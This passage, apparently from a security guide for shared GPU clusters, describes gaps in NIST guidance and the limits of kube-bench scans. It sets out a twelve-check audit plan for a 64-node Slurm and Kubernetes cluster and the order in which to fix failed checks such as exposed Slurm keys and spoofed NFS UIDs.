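NIST names Slurm and Kubernetes as schedulers and discusses container-based clusters in general terms. Neither its guide nor the draft overlay mentions MUNGE, Slurm's other keys, or what happens when those keys are stored as Kubernetes Secrets. A site could follow the advice for each scheduler and still let a Kubernetes user take over Slurm.

The draft overlay requires sites to clear GPU memory between users, but it doesn't compare ways for users to share a GPU at the same time, such as time-slicing and MIG. Guo and colleagues suggest that clusters with several tenants may need their own overlay.

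Both NIST documents also omit InfiniBand's partition and management keys. NIST recommends a separate management network for server controllers but doesn't discuss the known flaws in IPMI, the protocol it describes for them. An auditor needs NVIDIA's manuals for the InfiniBand keys and the server vendor's manuals for the controllers.

### What automated scanners can establish

kube-bench is a free program that compares a Kubernetes cluster with the CIS benchmark. It reads configuration files on the nodes, needs root to do so, and marks each check as PASS, WARN or FAIL, as described in GoLinuxCloud's *Audit Kubernetes Against the CIS Benchmark with kube-bench*.

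A scan can reliably detect wrong file permissions or a setting that has changed since last month. A warning usually means that a person has to decide something the scanner can't determine, such as whether a service account needs permission to read Secrets.

Kubermatic's *Benchmark on Kubernetes 1.35.2 with KKP 2.30.5* (2026) shows why the summary can mislead. The scan, from 1 July, reports no failures, but only 18 of its 59 results are unconditional passes. Another 26 are warnings, 12 are passes that depend on conditions, and three are failures that the company had listed in advance as expected. Such exceptions may be justified, but the auditor should read the reason for each. The scan also used version 1.12 of the benchmark, although CIS had already announced 2.0.1.

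Customers of a managed service usually can't log in to the control-plane machines to run these checks, so they have to rely on the provider's evidence. kube-bench doesn't check Slurm, InfiniBand, or how the shared filesystem handles false UIDs. A configuration scan also can't rule out that an attacker has already copied a key.

### An audit of 64 nodes

An example company cluster has 64 nodes, eight GPUs per node and 200 users. Slurm runs training jobs on 48 nodes, and Kubernetes runs notebooks and AI services on the other 16. slurmctld runs in a pod, so Slurm's keys are in Kubernetes Secrets. Home directories and checkpoints are on NFS.

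The table lists the checks in rough order of damage prevented per hour of work. The order is a judgement based on how much of the cluster a failure would expose, how often attackers have used the weakness, and how long the check takes. The hours are estimates for checking only, and repairs may take much longer. A check fails if any part of its pass condition is not met.

| Check | Hours | Evidence to ask for | Pass condition | Explained in |
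| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Second factor | 0.5 | An outside login attempt with a test user's key but no code | The login node and web portal both refuse | Controlling logins |
| 2. Internet exposure | 1 | A scan of every public address, with requests that carry no credentials | Only SSH and the portal answer, and both require a login | Keeping control planes off the internet |
| 3. Broad Kubernetes roles | 1 | All ClusterRoleBindings, with an owner and reason for each powerful one | No group of all users has added rights, and every cluster-admin account has a current need | Granting permissions |
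| 4. Slurm keys | 1 | A list of who can read Secrets or create pods in the slurm namespace, and the key's file permissions on the nodes | Only named administrators and Slurm's own programs have access | Protecting the keys |
| 5. Running versions | 1 | Kernel and Slurm versions from every machine, including storage servers and nodes under repair | Each machine meets the minimum or is out of service | Patching |
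| 6. Pod limits | 1.5 | An attempt to create a privileged pod in a user's namespace, and a connection to another team's pod | Kubernetes rejects the pod, and the connection fails | Containing a compromised pod |
| 7. False UIDs | 1 | An attempt by root on a compute node to open a test user's private directory as that user | The storage server refuses | Separating users |
| 8. Slurm job limits | 1 | A one-GPU job that tries to use other GPUs, and an SSH login to a node where the user has no job | The job sees one GPU, and the node refuses the login | Limiting a Slurm job |
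| 9. Management systems | 1 | Attempts from a compute node to reach a BMC and to use the InfiniBand manager's default password, plus the M_Key setting | Both attempts fail, and the M_Key level is 2 | Isolating the interconnect |
| 10. Logs | 2 | A test sudo command on a compute node and a request for a test Secret | Both appear on the log server within five minutes, and cluster administrators can't delete them | Detecting an intrusion |
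| 11. GPU cleanup | 2 | A job that leaves a GPU process and a temporary file behind, and the cleanup script's log | Both are gone, and the log shows a GPU reset before the next user's job | Limiting a Slurm job |
| 12. Recovery | 8 | A drill in which staff rebuild a node, replace Slurm's keys and contact each other without company email | The node works, the old keys don't, and everyone on the list answers | Detecting an intrusion |

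The first nine checks take about nine hours in total. Recovery comes last because the drill takes a full day.

The auditor can test GPU limits on one node of each type, but should collect software versions from all 64 nodes. Guo and colleagues suggest that scanning one node may be enough if the nodes are identical, but nodes may differ after an interrupted update. If two of the 64 still have an old kernel, a random sample of five has about an 85% chance of missing both.

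Suppose this cluster fails four checks. A monitoring tool can read every Secret, including Slurm's keys, so the cluster fails the checks on broad roles and Slurm keys. Two nodes returned to service after repair with an old kernel. Root on any compute node can also open other users' files on NFS.

The administrator should immediately remove the two old nodes from service, which takes minutes, and then narrow the monitoring tool's role. A copied key would still work after these changes, so Slurm also needs new keys. If the audit log shows suspicious reads of the Secrets, the site should treat this as an intrusion. Otherwise, it can replace the keys during the next maintenance period.

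The NFS problem will take longer to fix because Kerberos could require weeks of testing with long jobs. Until then, the administrator can move unreleased weights to separate storage that only the project's nodes can reach. The auditor should then repeat the failed tests from the same accounts and machines, because a corrected configuration file doesn't prove that the running system has changed.
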